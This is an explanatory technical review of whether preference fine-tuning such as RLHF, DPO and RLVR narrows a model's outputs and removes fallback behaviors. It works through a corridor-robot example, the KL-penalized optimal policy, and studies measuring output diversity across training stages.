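# Does preference fine-tuning remove behaviors that a model needs in new conditions?

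## The question and the terms it needs

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of many AI systems. It comes after a language model has learned to imitate text, or a robot has learned to imitate demonstrations. People compare the system's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A system that could do a task in several ways then tends to use the ways that score best. Researchers disagree about whether the system loses anything valuable as a result.

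Suppose a robot has to get past a crate in a corridor. Its trainers demonstrate the task a few hundred times, passing the crate on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and the robot learns to do both. They then reward it for speed. The left side is a little shorter, so after enough practice the robot goes left every time. If someone then parks a cart on the left, the robot needs to go right. It may still be able to, or the training may have erased that skill. Even if the skill is gone, the time saved on earlier runs may outweigh this one failure.

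### Policies and how people train them

A *policy* is a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs or actions. A robot's inputs are sensor readings and its outputs are movements, while a language model takes prompts and produces text. The *base model*, or base policy, is the system after it has been pretrained on a large body of text or trained to imitate demonstrations, but before any training on preferences or rewards.

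The corridor example assumes that the base policy goes left half of the time, which is optimistic about imitation learning. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that a standard imitation method, trained on well-balanced demonstrations and without any reward, settled on a single option in 97.6% of its runs on a simple pushing task. The base policy may therefore already lack some of the variety that people fear preference training will remove.

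*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is more imitation, on a smaller and better-chosen set of outputs. Someone writes or selects good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. SFT can narrow a model too. If every training prompt comes with one target answer, then a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly will give that answer with probability one, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*

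*Preference fine-tuning* trains a model on judgments about which outputs are better, instead of on target answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people evaluate the model's outputs. Second, another model, the reward model, learns to predict their evaluations as a score. Third, reinforcement learning shifts the model being trained, called the policy, toward outputs that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective, but it trains the policy directly on pairs of outputs in which one was judged better, without a separate reward model.

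*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses a program instead of people to score outputs. The program checks whether the answer to a math problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Because the optimization resembles RLHF's, people often cite studies of RLVR in arguments about preference training, but applying a finding about one to the other requires further argument.

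Most RLHF includes a brake, the *KL penalty*. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, train on the reward model's score minus β times the divergence from the model they started with, which in their case had already been through SFT. They set β to 0.05. A small β allows more movement. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so in their paper a large β allows more.)

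The penalty discourages narrowing but does not prevent it. A robot that goes from even odds to always-left has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracts only 0.035 points from its reward. A modest advantage in speed outweighs this. The policy with the highest combined score multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that output's reward.

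### What counts as a different behavior

A *mode* is one distinct way of answering or acting, such as passing the crate on the left. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) give the example of grasping a cup from one particular side. They also caution that an arm with spare joints can bend in many ways while the hand travels along nearly the same path, so a policy can look varied joint by joint and still have a single mode if modes are counted by where the hand goes.

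For text, too, calling a model "less diverse" is incomplete without saying what was counted. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sorts earlier studies by the kind of variety they measured, and different measures can give opposite results. In a study of code generation, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models varied less in wording and syntax than the models they were compared with. However, the preference-tuned models produced a wider range of programs that differed in meaning and met a quality standard, mainly because more of their programs were valid.

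*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and the conditions people use it in. The parked cart is one example. Kirk and colleagues test another by training models to summarize Reddit posts and then having them summarize news articles.

### Varied answers and a varied repertoire

*Per-input diversity* is how much a model's outputs vary when it gets the same input many times. Kirk and colleagues measure it by drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 test inputs, scoring each set of 16 for variety, and averaging the scores. In the following sections, *diversity collapse* means a large fall in this average during training. Many papers call it mode collapse.

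A model's *behavioral repertoire* is everything it can produce across all inputs, including what it rarely uses. It is easy to confuse with per-input diversity, which is how much the model's outputs vary for a single input, and much of the worry about preference training depends on this confusion. A robot that always goes left when the left is open and always goes right when the left is blocked has zero per-input diversity, because it makes the same choice every time it sees the same scene. Its repertoire still includes both behaviors, so it can go right when the cart blocks the left.

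Kirk and colleagues also compute a cross-input score over 500 outputs, one for each input. This score is closer to measuring a repertoire, and it can rank models differently from the per-input score. *ORPO* (2024), which introduces another preference method, compares that method with DPO on Phi-2, a small language model. The model trained with ORPO gave more uniform answers to any one prompt but more varied answers across prompts, which the paper takes as a sign that its responses were more specific to the instructions. Even a cross-input score covers only the inputs chosen for the test, so 500 pictures of an open corridor would not show whether a robot can go right.

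An early example from a real language model appears in the 2022 essay *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus. When janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random number between 0 and 100, it heavily favored 97, while the older base model davinci spread its answers fairly evenly. But when janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter generating a random number, the distribution was relatively flat. The varied behavior was still in the model's repertoire, but an ordinary question did not bring it out.

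Dierking and colleagues make a similar distinction for opinions and values. They use *default collapse* to mean that a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and *steerability loss* to mean that explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. An assistant that suggests a recipe with meat until the user mentions being vegan has a narrow default but is still steerable. Neither condition implies the other, but strong one-sided training produced both in their experiments, so a model with a narrow default may also fail to take other perspectives when instructed.

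Per-input diversity matters in its own right only when the policy cannot detect that conditions have changed. If the robot's sensors miss the cart, the blocked corridor and the open one produce the same input. A robot that always goes left will then fail on every attempt, while one that picks sides at random needs two attempts on average to get through, provided the failed attempts do no damage. When the policy can detect the change, it can adapt even if it always gives the same response to the same input.

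### Four claims

The worry that preference training removes something a model will later need is really four claims:

1. Training narrows the model's outputs.
2. The behaviors it pushes aside become unreachable.
3. Those behaviors would have worked in the new conditions.
4. Losing them costs more than the training gained.

All four claims must be true to justify regretting the training on these grounds, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

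Narrowing is the easiest to test, since it takes only repeated sampling. Unreachability is harder. A *suppressed* behavior is rare, but sampling, prompting or brief further training can bring it back. A behavior is *lost* if none of these works. Small samples cannot distinguish the two. If the robot still goes right once in a thousand runs, a batch of sixteen runs will miss this about 98 times out of 100. A chatbot's user can rephrase a question to recover a suppressed behavior, but a robot alone in a corridor has nobody to do this, so a one-in-a-thousand behavior may be effectively lost.

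People often don't ask whether the missing behavior would have worked, even though a base policy's varied behaviors include mistakes. Before it was trained for speed, the corridor robot sometimes went right, and suppose it also sometimes drove into the crate. Only going right is a *fallback behavior*, a mode that training did not favor but that works when the favored one fails. Longhini and colleagues call diversity "crucial" for robots that must cope with unforeseen situations. The claim is plausible, and they make it in their introduction as a reason for the work.

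Whether the gains from training outweigh the losses depends on how often conditions change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy gets past the crate on 90% of runs when both sides are open, but on only 45% when the cart blocks the left, because half of its attempts go that way. The trained policy succeeds on 99% of open runs and never when the left is blocked. The base policy then succeeds more often overall only if the cart is there on more than one run in six. If failing on a blocked run causes an injury instead of a delay, the base policy could be the better choice even when the cart is there much less often.

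In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) find that outputs are less diverse after training, while win rates on two news-summarization tasks rise from 26–48% for the base models to 83–95% for the finished ones. In a single experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models produced less diverse outputs than SFT models but did better on unfamiliar inputs.

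### Who worried, and who did not

The essay by janus did much to spread the idea that RLHF causes collapse, and its original title blamed RLHF. A correction later added at the top says that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and that the observations still stand but should be attributed to some "mystery method". *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture, where janus had done the work, reported that text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, did not favor 97 in the same way. It named supervised fine-tuning as a suspected cause, since that usually has no KL penalty to hold a model near its starting point. The post was later updated to address OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published soon after, which showed that RLHF had made that model's probabilities less well calibrated. Both posts relied on a handful of prompts and two or three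 commercial models, whose training methods nobody outside OpenAI knew in detail, so they could not have settled much either way.

Casper and colleagues listed this worry, under the name mode collapse, in their 2023 survey of RLHF's problems. They class it as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it and still be a form of RLHF. They explain that reinforcement learning rewards a policy for putting high probability on high-scoring outputs, while imitation trains it to match the frequencies in its data. They note that the result can be useful. An assistant that is 90% sure the answer is yes does better to reply "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. They see a problem when the preferences are themselves about frequencies, such as a preference for gender balance.

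In a separate entry of the same survey, Casper and colleagues warn that a policy can do badly in deployment even if every reward in training was correct, a problem they class as fundamental. The failure they describe is a policy that has learned to pursue the wrong goal competently. This differs from losing a useful alternative behavior, and it could occur in a policy with plenty of variety.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, were less worried about collapse. They described it as a model finding one policy that earns high reward and getting stuck there, ignoring others that may be equally good. They thought this was not necessarily a problem in itself, though it might be a sign of other, problematic differences between fine-tuned and pretrained models. They also saw little need for safety researchers to work on it, since developers had their own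 reasons to fix it.

They also suggested that collapse might be desirable for safety, because they wanted to use language models as predictors, above all of what careful humans would write. Pretraining penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to something a person did write, but much less for spreading some probability over things no person would write. On their analysis, preference training does the opposite: it penalizes outputs that people would find improbable or unacceptable, but penalizes a model only lightly for never producing some of the things humans write. Trimming the inhuman part of the distribution therefore helps someone who needs a faithful imitation of a human researcher.

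Both views date from early 2023 or the months just after it. When Kirk and colleagues published that October, they knew of no rigorous analysis of how the stages of RLHF affect diversity across different tasks. The argument for collapse as a safety feature concerns only outputs that no human would produce, so it doesn't cover the corridor robot's right-hand route, which its human trainers demonstrated on half of their runs.

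## How preference training reweights a model's alternatives in theory

Suppose the corridor robot has three routes past the crate. Before reward training, it takes route A on 60% of its runs, B on 30% and C on 10%. All three get it through, but A is the quickest, and the trainers score the routes 1, 0.8 and 0.5. If training uses a KL penalty and finds the best policy available, we can calculate exactly how often the robot should take each route afterwards. Real training may not find that policy.

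### The optimum

Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. For a policy π and a base policy π_ref, that is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over the outputs y, here the three routes. Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm and the two sums become one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )

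The terms in square brackets do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximizing reward without a KL penalty collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, the formula for the optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood.

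For the three routes the formula gives these probabilities:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.936 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.987 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.000007 | 0.998 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | about 2 in a trillion | 0.999995 |

As β falls, most of the gain in reward comes early. At β = 0.1 the robot already collects 0.987 of a possible 1, while taking B on about one run in sixteen. Reducing β to 0.02 adds only 0.013 of reward but makes B about 2,800 times rarer. Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

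No route's probability ever reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and a corollary titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", which says that if the base policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reaches what sounds like the opposite conclusion from the same equation, but only because it defines "collapse" differently. By its much stricter standard, a policy avoids collapse only if all its high-reward outputs have high probability. An ideally trained policy therefore suppresses behaviors without losing them, although in practice nobody will find a route by sampling if the robot takes it twice in a trillion runs.

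### Small differences, ties, and the direction of the penalty

Dividing the formula for one route by the formula for another cancels Z and leaves

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

GX-Chen and colleagues build most of their analysis on this ratio. The base robot takes A twice as often as B. The reward gap of 0.2 multiplies that ratio by exp(2), or 7.4, at β = 0.1, and by exp(10), or about 22,000, at β = 0.02. The ratio therefore grows exponentially with the reward gap. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one the base model produces equally often. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness does not remove the problem.

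The exponential can also promote a rare behavior. If C scored 1.1 instead of 0.5, it would overtake A for any β below about 0.056, even though the base robot takes A six times as often as C. GX-Chen and colleagues see the real function of β as setting the balance between outputs that the base model produces often and outputs that score well.

When two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the base model. If A and B both scored 1, the robot would still choose A twice as often as B at every value of β. Such ties are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. The optimum then keeps the variety in the base model's correct answers but doesn't make it more even, so a valid method that the base model uses in one of every thousand correct answers remains that rare.

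GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with full reward for both answers. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The formula explains the lean toward 1 but not a run that settles on 2, because the optimum would keep the base model's odds. Explaining such a run requires looking at how training proceeded as well as at the optimum.

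A popular remedy is to replace the usual reverse KL penalty with the forward KL, which averages over the base policy's outputs instead of the trained policy's. People often describe the reverse KL as "mode seeking" and the forward KL as "mass covering". That intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to complicated data. A single bell curve cannot match data with two peaks, so it fits one peak under the reverse KL and stretches across both under the forward KL. A large neural network can represent both peaks, so it does not face this trade-off.

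GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty is β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their base ratio. At β = 0.1, routes A, B and C get probabilities of about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. This policy is more varied than the reverse-KL one, but its average reward is lower, 0.969 instead of 0.987. Raising β to about 0.17 under a reverse-KL penalty gives the same average reward of 0.969, with B slightly more likely at about 0.135 and C less likely at 0.008. At equal reward, the direction of the penalty changes how the probability not given to A is divided between B and C, but has little effect on its total.

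### From split opinions to near-certainty

In RLHF the rewards come from comparisons, so it is worth asking how strong a preference it takes to produce a given gap. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work this out for two possible answers. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer answer y. Putting that difference into the optimum formula gives their Proposition 3.1:

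π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·p^(1/β)

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. If the base model is indifferent between two answers and people split 60/40, the trained model's odds are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. With an 80/20 split, it does so 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the values of β used in practice between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. A model trained from an indifferent base would reproduce the 60/40 split only at β = 1.

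On this scale, the gap of 0.2 between routes A and B means that people prefer A only about 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, that slight preference is enough to turn 2-to-1 odds into 15-to-1 odds.

The same proposition holds for RLHF and DPO, since they share an objective. It assumes that the reward model has captured the population's preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Whether amplifying the majority preference is a fault depends on why people disagreed. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that has amplified the majority may fail however many solutions it generates. But they note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. When one answer is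 better and some raters chose the other by mistake, amplifying the majority works like taking a vote.

### Collapse along the way

The optimum formula applies only when training includes a penalty, and some training has none. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, set β to 0 in their study of RLVR. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good under the objective, whether it uses one solution or a hundred. How the policy divides its probability among correct solutions therefore depends on the training process.

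In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyze that process in a simplified model. A policy picks one of several outcomes and receives a reward that depends only on the outcome. It has one adjustable number, a logit, for each outcome and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Training moves the logits continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest. There are no intermediate rewards, no sampling errors and no KL penalty.

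Let p_i be the probability of outcome i, and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Their Theorem 3.1 is that the log of the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Because of the extra factor of p, an outcome's logit moves in proportion to how often the policy already produces that outcome. Suppose the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that A and B score 1 while C scores 0.5. The average reward is 0.95, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.05. But A's logit rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and B's at only 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so A becomes even more likely relative to B although both score the same.

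Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, reach the same equation for a model that is a mixture of fixed policies. They prove that the weights of the inferior policies fall to zero, and that if two policies are equally good and better than the rest, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps rising.

In the three-route example, this idealized training slowly shrinks the share of B, the less likely of A and B, toward zero. By the time C has dropped from 10% to 0.1%, B has dropped from 30% to about 9%. A KL-penalized optimum would have kept A and B at two to one. B's share shrinks because the training keeps two quantities constant: the sum of the logits, and the difference between exp(−logit) for B and exp(−logit) for A. C's logit falls without limit, so A's must rise without limit to keep the sum constant.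 The constant difference then prevents B's logit from also rising without limit.

In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization or optimization algorithm. The theorem supports less than that:

- A KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes the objective, and the new optimum gives every outcome in the base policy's range some probability.
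- The algorithm matters too. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, the extra factor of p cancels. The log ratio then changes at the rate r_i − r_j, so equally good outcomes keep their ratio. Biologists know the resulting equation as a model of natural selection. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives it as the small-step limit for GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, when GRPO includes KL regularization.
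- If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the theorem predicts no movement at all.

Real training estimates its updates from a limited number of samples, which can separate outputs that the idealized equation would keep tied. Lochab and colleagues studied GRPO on a toy problem with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability exactly. Even when the policy started with equal odds, it sampled one correct output more often by chance, training amplified that output's lead, and the policy collapsed onto it. An output whose probability falls far below one over the batch size rarely appears in a batch, so it gets almost no reward signal and is unlikely to recover. Chance differences in sampling could explain why a model settles on 2 when its base version favored 1.

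### When a fallback is worth having

Now suppose a cart blocks route A and only B gets through. The harm from the robot's narrow choice of routes depends on what it can perceive and how many tries it has.

If the robot can see the cart, it needs no randomness, as long as B is still in its repertoire and it has learned to use B in that situation. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) recall the standard result behind this: when a policy can observe everything relevant about its situation, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

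Making a policy more random in every situation can hurt its performance. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) compares generic methods for adding randomness with the ideal behavior of an agent that accounts for its uncertainty about its surroundings. Such an agent might act deterministically in mazes like those it trained in, and explore at random only in mazes where it is less certain. Generic methods don't adjust for this difference in certainty, and the paper proves that their average performance in new conditions can be arbitrarily worse than the ideal.

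Randomness does help when the robot cannot see the cart but can tell that it has failed and try again. If it takes B with probability p on each independent try, its chance of getting through within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and it needs 1/p tries on average. The base robot, with p = 0.3, needs 3.3 tries on average, while the robot trained at β = 0.1 needs about 16 and the one trained at β = 0.02 needs about 44,000. Within ten tries, the base robot gets through 97% of the time and the robot trained at β = 0.1 gets through 48% of the time.

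According to Eysenbach and Levine, a policy that has to keep trying without remembering its failures does best by choosing each option with a fixed probability proportional to the square root of the probability that it is the right one. If exactly one route is open each day, and it is A on 90% of days, B on 9% and C on 1%, the best fixed probabilities are about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and the robot needs 1.82 tries on average. The base robot comes close, at 1.90. The robot trained at β = 0.1 needs 11.9, mostly because of the rare days when only C is open. A robot that always takes A never gets through on days when A is closed.

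A robot that remembers its failures does even better. If it tries A first, then B, then C, it needs only 1.11 tries on average, with no randomness. The remembered failure is an input, so this is again a case where the robot can detect the change. Random choice matters most when a policy cannot learn from its last attempt, or when several users sample from it separately.

If the robot gets only one try and can't tell which route is open, varying its route lowers its chance of success compared with always taking the best one. Its expected success rate is the average of the routes' success rates, weighted by how often it takes each one, so it can't exceed the best route's rate. On the same assumptions about which route is open, always taking A succeeds 90% of the time, while the robot trained at β = 0.1 succeeds 85% of the time and the base robot 57%. If carts blocked A so often that B was more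 likely to succeed, the robot should always take B.

The answer changes if the goal is to limit the worst case instead of raising the average. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change in conditions may disable any of the correct answers, up to some fixed number, then an even spread over all of them uniquely maximizes the probability that remains in the worst case. With three working routes and one about to close, an even spread guarantees success two times in three. Always taking A guarantees nothing, because A might be the one that closes. This is the right standard against an opponent who studies the policy and blocks its favorite route. A cart parked by chance is not such an opponent. (The arithmetic is also different for populations whose successes multiply over generations, the setting in which biologists speak of bet-hedging.)

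### What maximum-entropy training guarantees

The most developed theorem supporting varied policies concerns *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which rewards a policy for both its score and its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a base policy that gives every action the same probability. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) ask which disturbances such a policy can withstand. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then changes either the rewards or how the environment responds to actions.

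For changes to the rewards, their Theorem 4.1 proves that maximizing reward plus entropy is exactly equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward over a set of alternative reward functions. The set contains functions that are not too much lower than the original, and an adversary choosing from this set can concentrate the reductions on the actions the policy takes most often.

Changes to the environment's dynamics are closer to the parked cart example, and for these Theorem 4.2 gives a weaker result, a lower bound on worst-case performance. It also requires training on a different reward from the one the designer cares about. The original reward must be positive, because the substitute takes its logarithm and adds a term for how unpredictable the environment's next state is. Eysenbach and Levine call this substitute pessimistic and say it can be hard to compute. A policy trained on the original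 reward has no guarantee of robustness with respect to that reward.

The bound covers every change in dynamics whose size, averaged over the policy's own runs, stays within a limit. An adversary can make a few large changes or many small ones within that limit. The limit is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so the guarantee covers larger disturbances when the policy is more random.

The measure of a change's size depends on how improbable the new dynamics make transitions that were probable in training, and it grows without limit as such a transition becomes impossible. Strictly, then, the theorem covers a moved target, a shove or a slippery floor, but not a completely blocked route.

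The experiments showed robustness beyond what the guarantee covers. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robot arms to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The conventionally trained policy almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got around it. When they moved the puck mid-run instead, only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger displacements.

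A sharply tuned model keeps little of this protection, because the guarantee's budget grows with entropy and sharp tuning leaves little entropy. In the three-route example, the entropy of the robot's choice falls from 0.90 for the base policy to 0.24 at β = 0.1 and 0.0003 at β = 0.02 (in natural-log units), where the robot takes route A 99,998 times in 100,000. Slocum and colleagues point out that the entropy bonuses in ordinary reinforcement learning tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than those they needed to restore variety in language models.

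### Inputs that training never covered

The formula π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) applies separately to each input on which the policy is trained. Other inputs have no rewards to use in the formula. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so training on one input also changes its behavior on others, and the formula does not give the size of that change.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which this effect is extreme. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to imitate two characters in equal proportion. "Alice" correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labeled "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers on A-labeled questions only.

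As the reweighting theory predicts, the model came to answer as Alice every time, and its accuracy on A-labeled questions rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on B-labeled questions, which were not used in this training, fell from 40% to zero. Training on B-labeled questions instead lowered accuracy on A-labeled questions. The model still had the capabilities needed to answer both kinds of question, but it answered all inputs as the same character.

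They designed the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common. A network could also generalize in the opposite direction. The corridor robot may have learned to take A only when it sees a clear path on that side, so that it will switch to B at once if a cart blocks the way. Or it may have learned to take A whatever it sees. In an open corridor, both versions choose A and B with the same probabilities and earn the same reward, so no calculation from those rewards can determine which one the robot learned.

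## Measurements of output diversity across training stages

The theory predicts that preference training narrows a model's outputs by an amount that depends on β, the rewards and how training proceeds. Researchers measure the narrowing by sampling many outputs for the same prompts before and after each training stage. Their results depend heavily on what they count as a difference between outputs, and for several years they attributed the narrowing to different stages.

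### How to measure variety

The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* pools a model's outputs for a prompt and counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens (words or pieces of words). It then divides by the count expected from random draws from the vocabulary, so that length alone doesn't raise the score. This measure counts new wording as diversity even when the meaning is the same. When Karouzos and colleagues had models write stories, a fully trained model used more varied wording than the base model but wrote more similar stories. The score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the trained one, while a measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

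That measure of meaning uses a second model to convert each text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs, so it is near 0 when the outputs are interchangeable and near 1 when they are unrelated. It captures only the differences that the embedding model detects. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) instead examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Both became less varied even in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity, which developers usually check with word counts and embeddings.

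People often want to count a model's modes rather than measure the distance between its outputs. The Vendi score turns the similarities among K outputs into an "effective number" between 1 (all identical) and K (all unrelated). Two unrelated answers, each given half the time, score exactly 2. But 16 slight variations on one answer, with a similarity of 0.88 between every pair, score about 1.9. A score near 2 therefore doesn't show that a model has two ways of answering.

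Distinct outputs are easier to count when they fall into clear categories. The chance that two independent samples fall into the same category is the sum of the squared category probabilities, and one divided by that sum is another effective number. The base robot takes routes A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so its matching chance is 0.46 and it has 2.2 effective routes. After training at β = 0.1, it has 1.1. This measure doesn't depend on which routes the robot prefers, so if it took C 60% of the time and A 10%, it would still have 2.2 effective routes.

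Other measures use the model's next-token probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps, and find that it shrinks with alignment training and often falls as a response goes on. Token-level measures can miss repetition on a larger scale. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus retells an anecdote about a model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text, so that its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* pointed out that such a model could have many plausible next words at every step and still end every story at a wedding party.

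### The mistaken case against RLHF

When Conjecture published janus's essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* on November 8, 2022, the essay attributed text-davinci-002's bias toward the number 97 to RLHF. In another example, the model gave nearly the same reply each time it was asked "are bugs real?", that there is no one answer, and it often assigned its next token a probability above 99%. When janus changed a sentence partway through the reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same conclusion. Raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities, made little difference at 1.4 and soon produced nonsense at 1.9.

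RLHF was a plausible cause, and janus reports that in months of conversations with dozens of people, nobody objected that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF.

According to comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a separate correction post, OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Human preferences had therefore determined some of the training data, even though the training itself was imitation. OpenAI's Jan Leike said the rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, which outsiders could not check, text-davinci-002 may have copied a narrowness that RLHF produced.

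The Conjecture follow-up compared the output diversity of a base model, text-davinci-002 and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 on a few prompts. It found no consistent ordering, and on one prompt the base model's answers were the least varied. It also retested one of the essay's most striking cases, a story that text-davinci-002 kept ending early by having the narrator leave. The older base model davinci ended the story in much the same way in six of ten completions, so the prompt probably encouraged that ending.

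This comparison also had weaknesses. One commenter reported that text-davinci-003 was far narrower than text-davinci-002 at writing poems, which the test prompts did not cover. Another noted that both models descended from code-davinci-002, not davinci. The follow-up switched to the right base model, but the original essay had compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, so some of the differences janus saw may have come from pretraining.

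Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were increasingly unable to write from different perspectives. A sample of this size is better evidence of a trend than a handful of prompts, but the trend still can't be attributed to a training stage because OpenAI did not release the checkpoints in between.

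### Checkpoints from one model family

To attribute a loss of diversity to a training stage, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that stage. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a controlled series of models and measured the diversity of next-token predictions and complete outputs after each step. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two kinds of diversity differently. Later papers cite the study as evidence about different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, while Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, cite it as showing that SFT alone can reduce diversity.

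Other studies also disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) followed two generations of the open OLMo models through training and found that DPO reduced diversity the most on a story-writing task. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) attributed the loss of diversity on reasoning tasks to SFT.

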